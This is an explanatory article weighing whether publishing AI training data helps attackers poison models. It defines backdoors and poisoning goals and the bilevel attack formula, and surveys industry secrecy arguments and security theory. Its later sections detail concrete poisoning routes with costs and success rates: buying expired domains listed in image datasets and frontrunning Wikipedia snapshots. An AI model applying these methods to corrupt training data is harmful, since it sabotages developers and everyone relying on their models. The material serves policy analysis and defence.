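# Does disclosing training data make AI models easier to poison or exploit?

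## What can be disclosed about training data, and what is data poisoning?

Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learns from, such as web pages, books and computer code for a language model, or captioned pictures for an image generator. Training data disclosure means publishing any information about those examples, from a one-page summary to the files themselves. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished model behaves as they want. In AI policy debates, many developers argue that disclosure would help attackers poison a model or exploit it in other ways. Critics reply that attackers can manage without the information and that secrecy mostly hampers defenders. Which side is right depends largely on what the developer publishes and what the attacker is trying to do.

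### How a large model gets its data

Few developers describe this process in full, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The institute first collected text, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. It also used its own crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, to gather 238 million PDF documents from academic sites. Program code, mathematical papers and Wikipedia came from existing collections.

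The team then discarded most of the data. Deleting exact copies cut the web pages from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across documents, such as page headers and footers, and left 9.7 billion. Filtering removes documents because of their content. From the PDFs, the team removed spam, non-English text, papers with private personal details, and pages crowded with tables or numbers, leaving 108 million of the 238 million. For the web pages, the team used small automatic classifiers to assign each one a topic and a quality score.

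Mixing determines how much of the training data comes from each source. The team trained many tiny models on different blends, measured how well each did, and used the results to predict the best blend. They also repeated high-scoring pages. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times.

The result was a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training the model on this corpus is called pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers, and after that on a batch of long documents. Finally, they fine-tuned the model, a stage they call post-training. The model learned from sample answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and by trial and error on tasks with rewards.

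An attacker might poison the data at several of these points. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) considers two of them, the public web, where developers get pretraining data, and the outside contractors who often write fine-tuning data.

### Levels of disclosure

A developer can publish nothing about its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, 34 of which concern data, computing power and the other inputs to a model. Midjourney, which makes image generators, and the French developer Mistral met none of the 34. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the five indicators for the properties of the data, such as its size and languages.

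A summary by category gives the shares of broad kinds of material without naming sources. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports a training mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. An attacker can learn from this that code is a significant part of the mix, but not where that code came from. Companies can also disclose less about later models. Wan and colleagues credited Meta with disclosing the size of the training data for Llama 4, the next generation, but none of the other four properties.

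A list of named datasets or web domains is more specific. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that test whether a model saw a given text in training, reproduces a list of datasets for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The list has seven parts, including web pages from DCLM-Baseline, code from StarCoder, academic papers from peS2o and mathematical web pages from OpenWebMath. A list of web domains is about as specific, since it names a newspaper's site but not the articles. How much either kind of list reveals depends largely on whether the data is public. Naming a public dataset comes close to releasing the data, because anyone can download it, while naming a licensed archive reveals little more than the supplier.

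A developer can also disclose a list of the individual items in the training data. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of nearly six billion web addresses of pictures, with captions. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from those addresses. A developer can add cryptographic hashes to such a list, or publish hashes alone. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Nobody can reconstruct a picture or web page from its hash, but anyone who already has a file can check whether its hash is on the list.

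The most complete form of disclosure is releasing the full training data, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. They published the tokens they trained on, the larger pool of 9 trillion tokens from which they drew the pretraining mix, and the fine-tuning sets.

A developer can publish its training data without disclosing how and when it was processed, or the reverse. For Olmo 3, the institute released both. Its paper names the tools used to remove duplicates and the texts given to the quality classifier as good examples, many of them conversations with chatbots. It also gives cut-off dates of December 2024 for the PDFs, September 2024 for the mathematical web pages and March 2023 for Wikipedia. From the processing steps, someone planning to plant text could work out that posting one page on a thousand sites leaves about one copy after duplicates are removed, and that text written like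 a good chatbot answer is more likely to get a high score. A past cut-off date only confirms that they are too late to affect this model, so it would be less useful to them than advance notice of when the data will next be copied.

These levels include two kinds of disclosure. Data documentation describes a dataset's sources, size, dates and processing, as summaries and source lists do. Data availability is access to the data itself, as in a full release. A list of web addresses falls between the two, because it is formally a description, but anyone can use it to rebuild most of the data as long as the pages stay online. Wan and colleagues' scoring has separate indicators for describing the data and for giving a third party direct access to it.

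A company can document one aspect of its training data thoroughly and disclose nothing about another. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 92% in the same index for explaining how it acquired its data and 0% for the properties of the data, a group of indicators that includes outside access. Among the customary formats for documentation, Worth and colleagues distinguish datasheets and data cards, which describe one dataset for people who may build with it, from model cards, which describe a finished model and may or may not cover its data. They searched the public documents of 25 models behind reported AI incidents for ten items of information about the data and found two on average. Disclosure laws such as the EU's AI Act require a public summary of the data, not the data files.

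### Data poisoning and its goals

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished, corrupted model. Researchers sometimes use "poisoning" for both. The dispute about disclosure concerns data poisoning, in which the victim trains the model and the attacker can tamper only with the examples.

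*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main goals of data poisoning with a program that recognises road signs. An attacker may want general degradation, meaning as many mistakes as possible on ordinary signs. The crudest method is to flip labels, so that the training set contains stop signs marked as speed limits. The attacker may instead want one targeted error, so that the program reads a particular stop sign as a speed limit but handles every other sign correctly. A third goal is a backdoor, which makes the program read any stop sign with a chosen trigger, such as a sticker, as a speed limit, but otherwise work normally. A backdoor demands more of the attacker because someone has to put the trigger into the input when the model is in use, whereas the other two attacks require nothing further once training begins.

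In language models, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The hidden behaviour can be something other than a wrong label, and Fendley and colleagues give the example of a model that inserts an insult into its output. Backdoors worry security researchers because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it, so ordinary testing can miss them.

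Attackers also have to get past people who check the data. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that a human checker would call correct, and the harm comes from small changes to the example itself.

### The standard formula

All of these goals fit one mathematical statement. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, and Cinà and colleagues write it in nearly the same way. In simplified notation it is:

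$$\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; A(\theta^{\star}) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D_c \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

The right-hand part describes the victim and is easier to read first. $D_c$ is the clean training data and $D_p$ is the poison. The victim unwittingly trains on both together, written $D_c \cup D_p$. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which measures how badly a model with those parameters fits the data. The expression $\arg\min_{\theta}$ means "the parameters that make the loss smallest", and $\theta^{\star}$ is the resulting trained model.

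The left-hand part describes the attacker. $A$ is the attacker's loss, which is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisons the attacker is able and willing to use. It might be limited to a certain number of examples, or to pictures that differ too little from genuine ones for anyone to notice. The attacker searches $\mathcal{C}$ for the poison that makes $A$ smallest once the victim has finished training. This is a bilevel problem, because one minimisation sits inside another.

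The goals differ only in $A$. Write $E(V, \theta^{\star})$ for the trained model's error on a set $V$ of ordinary test examples. For general degradation the attacker wants that error large, so $A = -E(V, \theta^{\star})$. For a targeted error,

$$A = E(V, \theta^{\star}) + E(V_t, \theta^{\star}),$$

where $V_t$ holds the chosen targets together with the wrong answers the attacker wants for them. The second term rewards those wrong answers, and the first keeps the model accurate elsewhere so that nobody becomes suspicious. A backdoor uses the same sum, except that the examples in $V_t$ carry the trigger.

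To find out exactly what one candidate poison does, an attacker would have to train the model on it. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors to train the largest version of Olmo 3, at a cost they put at $2.75 million, and an attacker would have many candidates to try. Researchers therefore almost always use shortcuts. In a feature collision, for example, the attacker ignores the training run and adjusts a harmless-looking picture until an existing network represents it internally in almost the same way as the target picture. A model that later learns the harmless picture's label will tend to give the target the same label.

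Many backdoor attacks skip the search. The attacker picks a trigger by hand, pairs it with the desired behaviour in a batch of examples, and plants those examples in the training data. Cinà and colleagues note that this takes little computation, though the poison may be weaker and easier to detect than an optimised one.

That choice may affect how much an attacker gains from disclosure of the clean data $D_c$, which enters the formula only through the victim's training. An attacker who optimises the poison needs $D_c$ or an estimate of it, while one who writes a trigger by hand computes nothing from it. Experiments are needed to show how well a handwritten trigger works without knowledge of the corpus.

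### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can do

Surveys distinguish an attacker's knowledge from the attacker's capability. Cinà and colleagues use knowledge to mean whatever the attacker has learned about the clean training data, the model and how the victim trains it, and the inputs the model will receive in use. Capability is the power to change something. NIST lists six capabilities: control over part of the training data, over the model, over the inputs at the time of use, over the labels and over the source code, and the ability to send the model queries. In the formula, capability determines $\mathcal{C}$, and how well the attacker can predict the result of training on $D_c \cup D_p$ depends on knowledge.

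Researchers usually assume that an attacker has one of a few standard levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and the settings of the training run. Few real attackers know this much, but both surveys defend the assumption as a worst case for testing defences. A surrogate-data attacker cannot see the training data, so they collect similar data, called a surrogate dataset, and train a surrogate model on it. They then compute the poison as a white-box attacker would and plant it, hoping that what worked on the surrogate model also works on the original. A strict black-box attacker knows nothing about the data or the model and can at most send queries and read the answers.

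The labels vary across papers. NIST calls an attacker who holds data resembling the training data "gray-box", while Cinà and colleagues file the surrogate method under "black-box transfer". Real threat models also mix the cases. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes a data-poisoning attack that aims to make a language model leak private records. The attacker knows the format of the records and can consult a surrogate model while writing the poison, but after deployment can only query the victim's model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* defines its attacker by capability, as someone who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will.

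White-box knowledge can include the training data, the model's design and the training settings. If a white-box attack beats a black-box one, any of these may explain the advantage, and only an experiment that varies just the attacker's knowledge of the data can show whether that knowledge helped. An attacker who can't see the data may still know the rest. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the training procedure the victim will use.

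Disclosure directly increases what an attacker knows. A summary by category tells a black-box attacker roughly what to collect for a surrogate dataset. If the developer names the datasets, the attacker can collect much of the actual training data. A full release gives them $D_c$ itself, but not the model's design or settings unless the developer publishes those too. NIST considers access to training data significant even for an attacker who cannot modify it, because they may need to see the data to mount the stronger white-box attacks.

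Disclosure changes an attacker's capability only indirectly. Reading a datasheet does not let anyone alter a training example, but a list of sources may name a site that the attacker can edit, or a web address whose owner has let it lapse. The attacker can then use that knowledge to control some of the data in a later download. Attackers also have some capability without any disclosure. Goldblum and colleagues observe that outsiders can put corrupted material on the open web and wait for crawlers to collect it.

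## What is the argument for secrecy, and what does security theory say about it?

Companies mostly make the security argument for keeping training data secret in filings to governments, usually in a sentence or two among longer arguments about copyright and trade secrets. The exact wording matters because a general worry about attackers could refer to data poisoning, theft of the model or a rival copying how the model was built, and each would need different evidence.

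### What the proponents have written

GPT-4 is the best-known early case of a developer withholding details of its training data. In 2020, OpenAI had published a table of the datasets used to train GPT-3, with each one's share of the training mix. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company said only that it had used publicly available data and data licensed from other firms. It withheld how it had built the dataset, along with the model's size and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not explain how someone could use details of the dataset to cause harm.

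OpenAI returned to the subject in early 2025, when the UK government consulted on AI and copyright and asked whether developers should disclose the sources of their training material. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), the company accepts a high-level narrative description but opposes anything as detailed as a list of individual works or web addresses. It argues that such a list would raise trade-secret concerns, and that publicising what developers know about data and training would change the competition between them and "could have national security implications". Maher (2025) quoted that last phrase from OpenAI in *‘Unsustainable status quo’*, an article for the trade paper Press Gazette. OpenAI supports the claim only with a link to a report on AI and national security from Harvard's Belfer Center. The claim comes straight after the remark about competition, so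 OpenAI is probably worried more about foreign developers copying the methods than about sabotage.

In the same reply, OpenAI also objects on more commercial grounds, as it expects more transparency to intensify rights holders' demands for mass licensing of their data. Maher reports that the chairs of two parliamentary select committees rejected the trade-secret argument in a joint letter, saying that only the model itself would count as a trade secret under UK law.

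Google, replying to the same consultation, was more direct about attackers. It listed two major risks of requiring disclosure, the first to security, because disclosure "could equip bad actors with the knowledge to attack the model", and the second to trade secrets. The security warning is a single sentence and does not specify an attack. Elsewhere in the reply, Google mentions that it trains its language models on publicly available internet text such as blog posts, media transcripts and public conversation forums. That is already a summary by category, and it includes places where almost anyone can write. If Google considers that summary safe to publish, its objection must be to finer detail.

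Trade associations make similar points. In *AI Transparency* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) announced a template for reporting on training data. Companies using it would disclose the types of data, the main sources and how they select the data. The first principle behind the template is that transparency "may not compromise AI model safety, trade secrets, or confidential business information". CCIA lists safety there without explaining how disclosure might endanger it.

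The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, has made the most explicit security argument of the group. When NIST asked for comments on a planned standard for documenting datasets and models, the association replied that specific details on model weights or training data could give "a roadmap to adversarial actors". The association would let regulators and business customers see more than the public, partly under confidentiality agreements. Its filing groups weights with training data, but an attacker who has the weights can run the model privately and compute inputs that fool it, which isn't possible with only a description of the data.

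None of these statements mentions data poisoning or cites an experiment or incident in which published information about training data helped an attacker. Google and the Business Software Alliance write about attackers in general, CCIA mentions safety alongside business secrets, and OpenAI's 2025 reply rests mainly on competition. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the companies' word, though it doesn't make a security argument wrong.

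The companies' objections are also narrower than their general language suggests. OpenAI accepts a narrative description, CCIA's template covers main sources, and the Business Software Alliance wants the public to have plain-language overviews. They mainly oppose lists of individual items and detailed accounts of processing.

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) share the concern. Their paper, *Implementing Responsible AI*, catalogues tensions between the principles that governments and companies have set for AI. They say a transparent developer describes its training datasets and training procedure, among other things. But they warn that malicious or mischievous people could use information about a system to exploit it, so transparency may need limits. They advise considering who needs to know what. The paper draws on existing literature and doesn't measure how much any particular disclosure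 helps attackers.

OwnYourAI's *Treading the Transparency Tightrope* is a consultancy's summary of a taxonomy by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues, who analysed documents from researchers, campaign groups, policy-makers and commercial developers. On this second-hand account, the taxonomy lists four risks of data transparency. Contamination happens when test questions accidentally leak into training data and inflate a model's scores, which is unrelated to poisoning. Competitiveness means losing an advantage over rivals. Safety covers exposure to harmful or private material in the data, and malicious uses of it. Scrutiny means lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation.

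The same taxonomy also lists four benefits of disclosure: accountability, innovation, the integrity of datasets and models, and the ability to judge whether a model suits a task. According to OwnYourAI, Scheuerman and colleagues' main point is that a disclosure can be a risk to one party and a benefit to another. Scrutiny is the clearest case, because when outsiders find illegal material in training data, the developer loses but the people in that material gain. A filing that mentions only "risk" can therefore mix dangers to the public with dangers to the company.

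In practice, secrecy is common. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power and what happens to their models after release. The average score in their index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from a harder test, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and made several of them more demanding, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies also differ widely under the same test, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney both scoring 14. The index covers much more than data, but IBM's result shows that a member of the Business Software Alliance can be far more open than most of its competitors.

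### The argument as a product

Because the proponents don't describe the attack, anyone who wants to test the argument for poisoning has to spell it out. An attacker who plants material for a developer to collect needs three things to happen in turn. The developer has to take the poison into the corpus, the poison has to get through duplicate removal and filtering, and the model has to learn the intended behaviour from it. The chance of success is a product:

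$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{enters}) \times P(\text{survives} \mid \text{enters}) \times P(\text{changes the model} \mid \text{survives})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each chance after the first applies only if the previous step succeeded. If the poison has a 50% chance of entering, a 20% chance of surviving the filters and a 50% chance of changing the model, the attack works 5% of the time. Disclosure helps the attacker only if it raises one of these chances or reduces the money or effort an attempt takes.

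Different disclosures can help an attacker at different steps. A list of sources can raise the chance that poison enters the training data, and a description of the filters can raise the chance that it survives them. The full data can raise the chance that the poison changes the model, but only if the attacker optimises the poison. A summary by category does little for any of these steps, though it might save an attacker from planting poisoned code for a model that learns only from prose.

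A hypothetical example shows how much a source list might help an attacker. Suppose an attacker can edit 20 websites, and the developer collects text from 5 of them. If the sources are secret, the attacker picks one site at random and has a 25% chance of getting text into the corpus. If the developer publishes the list, the attacker can choose one of those 5, and the chance rises to 100%. Disclosure therefore quadruples the chance of entry and, if nothing else changes, the chance that the attack succeeds.

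But the attacker doesn't have to stop at one site. The chance that three random sites all miss is

$$\frac{15}{20} \times \frac{14}{19} \times \frac{13}{18} \approx 0.40,$$

so three postings get something into the corpus with a chance of about 0.60. Five postings raise that to 0.81 and eight to 0.95. An attacker who can post for nothing would hardly miss the list. One who has to buy an expired web domain, or spend months earning an editor's trust, would much rather do it once than eight times.

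Secrecy protects more when the attack needs a certain number of poisoned pages. In the example, only a quarter of random postings land on a site the developer uses. To get ten poisoned pages into the corpus, the attacker has to plant about forty on average without the list, but only ten with it. The extra thirty also give website owners more chances to notice the attack.

How much the list helps an attacker depends heavily on what share of the sites they can edit is used for training. If the attacker could edit 20,000 sites and the developer still used only 5, three random postings would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, so the list would be extremely valuable. If the developer used 18 of the 20, a single random posting would succeed nine times in ten. A model that learns from most of the public web is closer to the second case, and one fine-tuned on a handful of specialist forums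 is closer to the first.

A list of sources published after training comes too late to help an attacker poison that model, and it helps with the next one only as far as the developer uses the same sources again. Disclosure can also lower the chance that poison survives, if outsiders find it in a published dataset and the developer removes it before the next training run. The argument for secrecy is based only on what attackers gain, but security theorists have long tried to weigh that against what defenders gain.

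### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the problem of the key

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply lessons from computer security to AI transparency. They trace the modern view of secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six principles for military ciphers in 1883. One was, roughly, that a system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

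Neither of them meant that an army should have no secrets. A cipher has a design, which every user of the system shares, and a key, which the sender and receiver choose. Kerckhoffs wanted the key to be the only part that had to stay secret. Many people handle the design over many years, so it will probably leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive. A key is short, and if it leaks, the users can pick a new one.

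Training data fits neither half of this division well. It resembles a key in that it is specific to one model and nobody needs it to use the model. But it would make a bad key, because much of it comes from the public web and an attacker can guess a good part of it. Data suppliers, contractors and former employees know some of the rest. Above all, if the data leaks, the developer can't quickly replace it, because that means training the model again.

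A leaked list of training sources is also less damaging than a stolen cipher key. A thief with the key can read the messages at once, but an attacker with the list still has to plant the poison, get it through the filters and make it work. The leak makes only the first of these steps easier.

Some facts about training data are like keys. The date of the next web crawl is short, easy to change and useless to an attacker once it has passed. The choice of a random sample from a much larger set of known sources is similar. The names of the main sources are more like the design, because they change slowly and many people know them. A developer could therefore publish its sources, keep the crawl dates and sample choices private, and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle.

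If the names of data sources count as part of a system's design, then under Kerckhoffs's principle a developer should assume that attackers know them. This is a rule for planning and doesn't require the developer to publish the names. A company could keep its source list private and still test its filters against an attacker who has seen it. Hall and colleagues likewise write that the principles of transparency in security don't require a developer to reveal every detail of a system.

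Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that cipher designers are safe to publish because their methods stay strong even when the enemy knows everything except the key. No developer can prove that its filters for web text catch every poison. If good defences don't exist yet, attackers' ignorance may be providing some of the protection, and publishing would remove it before anything else was ready to replace it. Whether this holds depends on how much ignorance hampers an attacker, and the work of Kerckhoffs and Shannon can't settle that for machine learning.

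### When openness helps both sides equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson asked the equivalent question about software, whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. He concluded that under ideal conditions it helps both equally.

His reasoning starts from a pattern in software testing. In a large program with many bugs, testers find the easy ones first, and new ones turn up more and more slowly. After $t$ hours of testing and fixing, further testing uncovers bugs at a rate of about $K/t$, where $K$ is a constant. Now suppose that hiding the code makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. The defenders' $t$ hours achieve only what $t/\lambda$ hours would have achieved with the code in view, so more bugs remain. Someone who could see the code would find them at a rate of $\lambda K/t$. But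 the attackers can't see it either, and work $\lambda$ times more slowly, so they find bugs at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \times \frac{\lambda K}{t} = \frac{K}{t}.$$

In Anderson's model, people find bugs at the same rate whether a program's code is open or hidden. Hiding the code leaves more bugs in place but makes each one harder to find, and the two effects cancel out. Anderson expected real systems to depart from this balance, for example where a vendor has little incentive to fix the faults that others find.

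For training data, the weak points might be sources that an outsider can easily corrupt. Attackers and defenders both want to find these sources, whether to exploit them or to drop them from the corpus. Secrecy hampers attackers and outside defenders, but not the developer's own staff, who can inspect the corpus either way.

Anderson's formula can be extended to cover that difference. Let the developer's staff spend $t_{\text{in}}$ hours looking for weak points, and let outsiders spend a further $t_{\text{out}}$ hours if the developer publishes the data. Suppose that under secrecy the outsiders contribute nothing. Attackers then find the remaining weak points at these rates:

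$$\text{secrecy: } \frac{K}{\lambda \, t_{\text{in}}} \qquad\qquad \text{disclosure: } \frac{K}{t_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}}$$

Disclosure leaves attackers worse off when $t_{\text{out}} > (\lambda - 1)\,t_{\text{in}}$. In the invented example with 20 websites, an attacker without the list needed about four times as many postings, so $\lambda$ is about 4. At that value, outsiders would have to do more than three times as much useful checking as the developer's own staff to leave attackers worse off. If $\lambda$ were only 1.2, they would have to do just over a fifth as much as the staff.

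This extension is only a sketch. It assumes that weak points are used up and not replaced, like bugs in a finished program, but the web gains new pages and loses old domains every day. It also assumes that outsiders look for weak points and that the developer acts on what they report. Hall and colleagues cite security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open-source software is safer only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. They also cite an argument that those who benefit from such software have too little incentive to work on it.

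Both conditions could fail for training data. A corpus of several trillion tokens is too large for anyone to read, so outsiders would have to check it with automated searches, which take time and computing power. A developer can repair a program with an update, but can't reliably undo the effect of a poisoned example on a finished model without further training. Outsiders' reports are therefore most useful before the next training run.

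### Swire's model and repeated attacks

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire proposed judging any disclosure, whether of military plans or software, by how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Publishing a convoy's route helps the enemy a great deal and the convoy's own side very little. Publishing source code may tell skilled attackers little that they couldn't work out, and may bring in many people who find and fix faults. Swire used the model to explain why soldiers favour secrecy and software engineers often favour openness, without either group being mistaken.

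Different disclosures about training data fall at different points on this scale. Disclosing the name of a famous public dataset may help attackers little, because they would have guessed it, but it lets researchers download and examine the same data. Disclosing the exact threshold at which a filter rejects a page helps an attacker write a page that passes. It also helps researchers, but probably fewer of them. Similarly, the Business Software Alliance argues that details of curation and annotation will have limited use for the public. That may be true of most readers, but the defenders in Swire's model don't have to be typical members of the public, and a few security researchers who understand the details could be enough to find a fault.

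Swire also argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. In one of his examples, a pit covered with leaves may catch the first soldier who walks over it, but the others will then go around it. A secret loses its value faster when there are more attacks, when attackers learn more from each one and tell one another, and when defenders don't change the arrangement between attacks. Swire thought that secrecy usually protects software poorly for these reasons, since attackers can try a program thousands of times at almost no cost and share what they find.

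Poisoning the pretraining data of a large model is slow. The attacker has to plant the material, wait for the developer to collect it, and then wait for the finished model, so they may not find out for months whether the attack worked. On this count, secrecy about training data should last longer than secrecy about a firewall, and the developers' case for secrecy is stronger than the usual dismissal of security by obscurity suggests.

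Other features of the attack also shorten the time that secrecy helps. Several developers copy the same public web, so an attacker can target all of their models by planting poisoned text once. An attacker who later triggers the backdoor successfully also learns that the poisoned source was in the corpus. Developers rarely change their sources, because Wikipedia and Common Crawl are useful for one model after another, so an attacker who knows what was in an old corpus can infer much about the next. Fine-tuning can be faster and more frequent than pretraining, so an attacker who poisons fine-tuning data may learn sooner whether it worked.

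### Why secrecy helps but makes a poor foundation

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a system can protect it. If an engineer builds in the best available defences and also keeps the design private, attackers have to spend effort working out the design before they can look for faults. The phrase "security by obscurity" is a criticism only of using secrecy as the main protection.

The product formula gives the same result. In the example of the 20 websites, suppose one developer keeps its list secret but has a poor filter that lets 80% of poison through. An attacker who posts once at random has a 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, chance of getting poison past the filter. A second developer publishes its list but has a good filter that lets only 10% through, so an attacker who knows where to post succeeds 10% of the time. Secrecy still helps whenever the filter stays the same, so the second developer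 could cut that figure to 2.5% by keeping its list secret too.

If the secret gets out, the first developer's risk rises from 20% to 80%, and it can't make the list secret again. A leak wouldn't raise the second developer's risk. A developer also can't reliably tell whether an attacker has learned its sources, so it may keep assuming a 20% risk after the true figure has changed. Hall and colleagues describe relying on obscurity as risky at best and, at worst, a source of false security.

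Security researchers also argue that secrecy does indirect harm. Hiding a system doesn't remove the flaw that makes it vulnerable, whereas publishing an attack puts pressure on the system's owner to fix the flaw and teaches engineers elsewhere what to avoid. For that reason, the field came to value papers describing attacks, which had once been controversial. Researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw first, though, and make it public after a delay that leaves time for a repair, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

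That custom doesn't transfer neatly to training data. Most entries on a source list aren't flaws, and a developer publishing one can't know which entries an attacker will find useful. But the developer can reduce the risk by checking the list beforehand for lapsed domains and pages that anyone can edit, and dropping or replacing the worst of them. A developer that never expects to publish has less reason to do this check. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it did, because developers that keep their sources private rarely describe their filters in detail either.

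## Do published source lists show attackers where to plant data?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get poison into large public datasets. In the first, an attacker buys lapsed domains that appear in a dataset and so controls what their old web addresses return. This requires the dataset's list of web addresses. The second targets Wikipedia and requires the schedule on which the site copies its articles. Five of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. When Google later warned the UK government that disclosure could help attackers, it didn't mention the paper, although the paper is the best evidence for that warning.

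### Lapsed domains on a list of addresses

Many image datasets, like LAION-5B, list web addresses and captions but leave out the pictures because of storage costs, copyright or privacy. People may download the pictures years after the makers created the list, and by then an address may return something else. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap, because the makers and later users see different versions of the same data.

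The paper's example relies on domain names expiring. If the holder stops paying, anyone can buy the domain and choose what it returns to every later visitor. The buyer doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, but can't alter the captions, which are fixed in the list. The paper assumes an attacker with little money or skill who knows only the addresses, and learned them from the list the dataset's makers published.

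The team first measured ten datasets released between 2010 and 2022. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. The share of pictures on expired domains ranged from 0.29% for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces. Some expired domains aren't for sale, so the team also calculated the share of each dataset's pictures whose domains someone could buy for $1,000 in total. That share was at least 0.01% for LAION-2B-en and at least 0.61% for FaceScrub, another set of faces.

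Older lists were generally easier to poison, but a new list could be vulnerable too. On the day the COYO-700M dataset came out, an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of its images by spending $1,000 on expired domains. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the image addresses, and some of the domains expired during that time.

The cost is easiest to see for LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million pictures. At prices from July 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of it for $60 a year:

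$$408{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 40{,}800 \text{ pictures}, \qquad \frac{\$60}{40{,}800} \approx \$0.0015 \text{ per picture}$$

Larger shares cost more per picture, because the attacker first buys the domains that supply the most pictures per dollar. With $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05%, or 204,000 pictures, at about half a cent each. The address list lets the attacker look for these domains, since it shows how many pictures each lapsed domain supplies and includes their captions.

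Carlini and colleagues tested whether so few pictures could affect a model by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image-and-caption model on it. For each picture they wanted the model to mislabel, they replaced 1,000 training pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, that had suitable captions and were hosted on domains an attacker could afford. The model gave the wrong label they had chosen to 60% of the targeted pictures. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag 90% of the targeted harmless pictures as unsafe.

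They also checked that people still download these lists. They bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, set them to return a "not found" error, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, and their method probably missed some.

This is the strongest argument for keeping sources secret. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers can use a real list as in the example of the 20 websites, at a price almost anyone could pay. But the attack harms people who rebuild a dataset from its addresses. A developer that trains on its own stored copies isn't affected by later changes at those addresses, so publishing the list after training would mainly expose outsiders who tried to recreate the dataset.

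### Wikipedia's snapshot schedule

Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but other editors often undo the damage within minutes. Developers rarely train on the live site, because Wikipedia forbids crawling it and offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot program copies the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it a minute later. Making an edit just before the page is copied is called frontrunning.

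In 2022, snapshots of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each one took nearly a day and copied the articles in a regular order. From the public records of earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. In 18 months of edit history, they also found that about 32% of reversed edits had stood for more than an hour. From these two findings, they estimated that an attacker could get 6.5% of malicious edits into a snapshot.

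The team calculated the 6.5% without making any edits. They deliberately kept it low in some respects, assuming one attempt per article and counting an edit as a failure if there was any doubt about whether it came in time. But they did not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which they expected would keep a real attacker well below that share. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

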